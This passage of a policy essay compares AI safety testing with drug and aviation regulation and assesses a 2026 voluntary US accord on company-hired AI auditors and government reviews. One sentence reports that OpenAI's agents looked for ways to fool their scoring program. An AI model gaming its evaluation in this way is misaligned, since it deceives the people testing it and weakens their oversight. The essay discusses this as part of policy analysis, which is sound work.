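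A chemist in 1930 could buy a suspect medicine at a pharmacy and analyze its contents. AI testers can buy access to a released model, but they normally cannot inspect its weights or switch off its safeguards without the developer's help. Developers may also keep their most capable models for internal use, leaving testers nothing to buy. Access is therefore harder to get for AI than it was for drugs, though the FAA's confusion about MCAS shows that even a legal right to information does not guarantee that officials get all of it.

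The lack of a measurement standard is a weaker reason for treating AI differently. The FDA began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1938, ten years before Britain's Medical Research Council published its trial of the antibiotic streptomycin, often called the first modern randomised trial. Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. Regulators made decisions for decades while scientists improved the methods, and they would have protected fewer people if they had waited.

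AI adds two difficulties. Developers release new models every few months, so a test can go out of date before anyone has agreed on it. The system being tested can also interfere with the result. At PIP, it was the managers who hid the industrial silicone in the implants, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents themselves looked for ways to fool their scoring program.

Small pools of experts are normal in technical industries. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so many of the people who understand its planes have worked for it. The FDA has a much larger pool, since hospitals and universities train thousands of specialists, yet it still struggled to avoid experts with conflicts of interest. AI was closer to aviation in 2023, except that many experts who had no tie to a developer depended on the same philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy.

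In Pham-Kanter's study of drug advisers, ties to several competing companies seemed to do less harm than a tie to one. AI researchers had fewer ways to spread their ties, because there were only a few leading developers and a few large funders of safety research. The study covered drug companies, so it is only weak evidence of how a charity's money affects advice, but it does suggest that more funders would help, even if each had strong opinions.

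Voluntary cooperation also has a good precedent. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963 under the physician Derrick Dunlop. It had no legal powers, but the drug industry's trade associations promised that their members would not test a new drug on patients or sell it against the committee's advice. The arrangement mostly worked. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1968, and the licensing system replaced the voluntary one in 1971.

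Drug companies agreed to wait for the Dunlop committee's approval, whereas AI companies promised Britain in 2023 only to let testers look at their models. Ministers in the 1960s also treated the voluntary drug scheme as temporary until they could pass a law. The AI arrangements had lasted three and a half years by the end of 2026, which was not unusually long, but neither Britain nor the United States had made government testing compulsory.

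The four conditions had rarely all applied at once, and AI was developing much faster than drugs had in the 1960s. Both facts justified borrowing people quickly and accepting imperfect tests, but not keeping registers and contracts secret, because governments could have published those without access to a model or an agreed way of measuring risk.

### Company-hired auditors in December 2026

The United States has since turned to a form of outside checking that the companies arrange themselves. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

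- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates with the White House. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold the first board review by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

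Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. This could help if the auditor points out gaps in a draft, but a firm that helps write the standards should not also judge whether they work. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

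The accord also does not specify who can be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define the necessary qualifications or independence, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favoured accredited ones. The criticism is still correct, and PIP's inspector had to meet more official requirements than the accord sets.

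An auditor that a company hires has a different job from an evaluator that a government commissions:

| | Auditor hired under the accord | Evaluator commissioned by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The company | Officials |
| Who pays | The company, as the client | The government, under contract |
| Main question | Do the company's controls work? | What can the model do, and how dangerous is that? |
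| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | The government |
| Who can act on a bad result | The company | The government, as far as the law allows |
| Who controls access to the model | The company | Usually still the company |

An auditor could correctly report that a company follows all its own procedures even though those procedures overlook a serious danger. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system for a decade without discovering what was in the implants. By contrast, an evaluator who tries to get a model to break into a computer is checking the product itself. The White House's phrase "to monitor model safety" could describe either job, so which one a hired auditor does depends largely on the six contracts.

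A company that chooses its own auditor can also influence the audit without making threats. It can pick a firm known to be lenient, ask a narrow question and hire someone else the following year. Desai suggests that auditors disclose their commercial ties before they start, publish their methods and have independent reviewers check their work. Nonprofit evaluators might avoid some of the pressure, but METR, the successor to ARC Evals, does not take payment from AI companies, so it could probably serve as an auditor only if a company accepted an unpaid one.

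Company-hired auditors have a large advantage in access. A developer can show its own contractor internal systems and unreleased models that it would hesitate to show a government, and the auditor can see how staff respond when a control fails. A state-chosen evaluator is more independent but may see much less. Governments can also choose evaluators badly, or lean towards a company, as the FAA's managers did with Boeing.

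Listed companies in the United States choose and pay their financial auditors too, and investors still find the audits useful. But Congress tightened the rules in 2002, after the energy company Enron and its auditor collapsed. A public board now inspects audit firms, the firms are barred from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and investors can sue over false accounts. The AI accord includes a company-paid auditor and a board committee, but not the inspections or legal duties. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

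Washington also has voluntary government reviews, which Trump ordered in June 2026. The order asks for access to models 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. One adviser quoted there says Trump delayed signing after industry objected. Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August. As they prepared to brief companies on it, the White House would not say whether the public would ever see it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Outsiders may therefore find the government's reviews no easier to check than the companies' audits.
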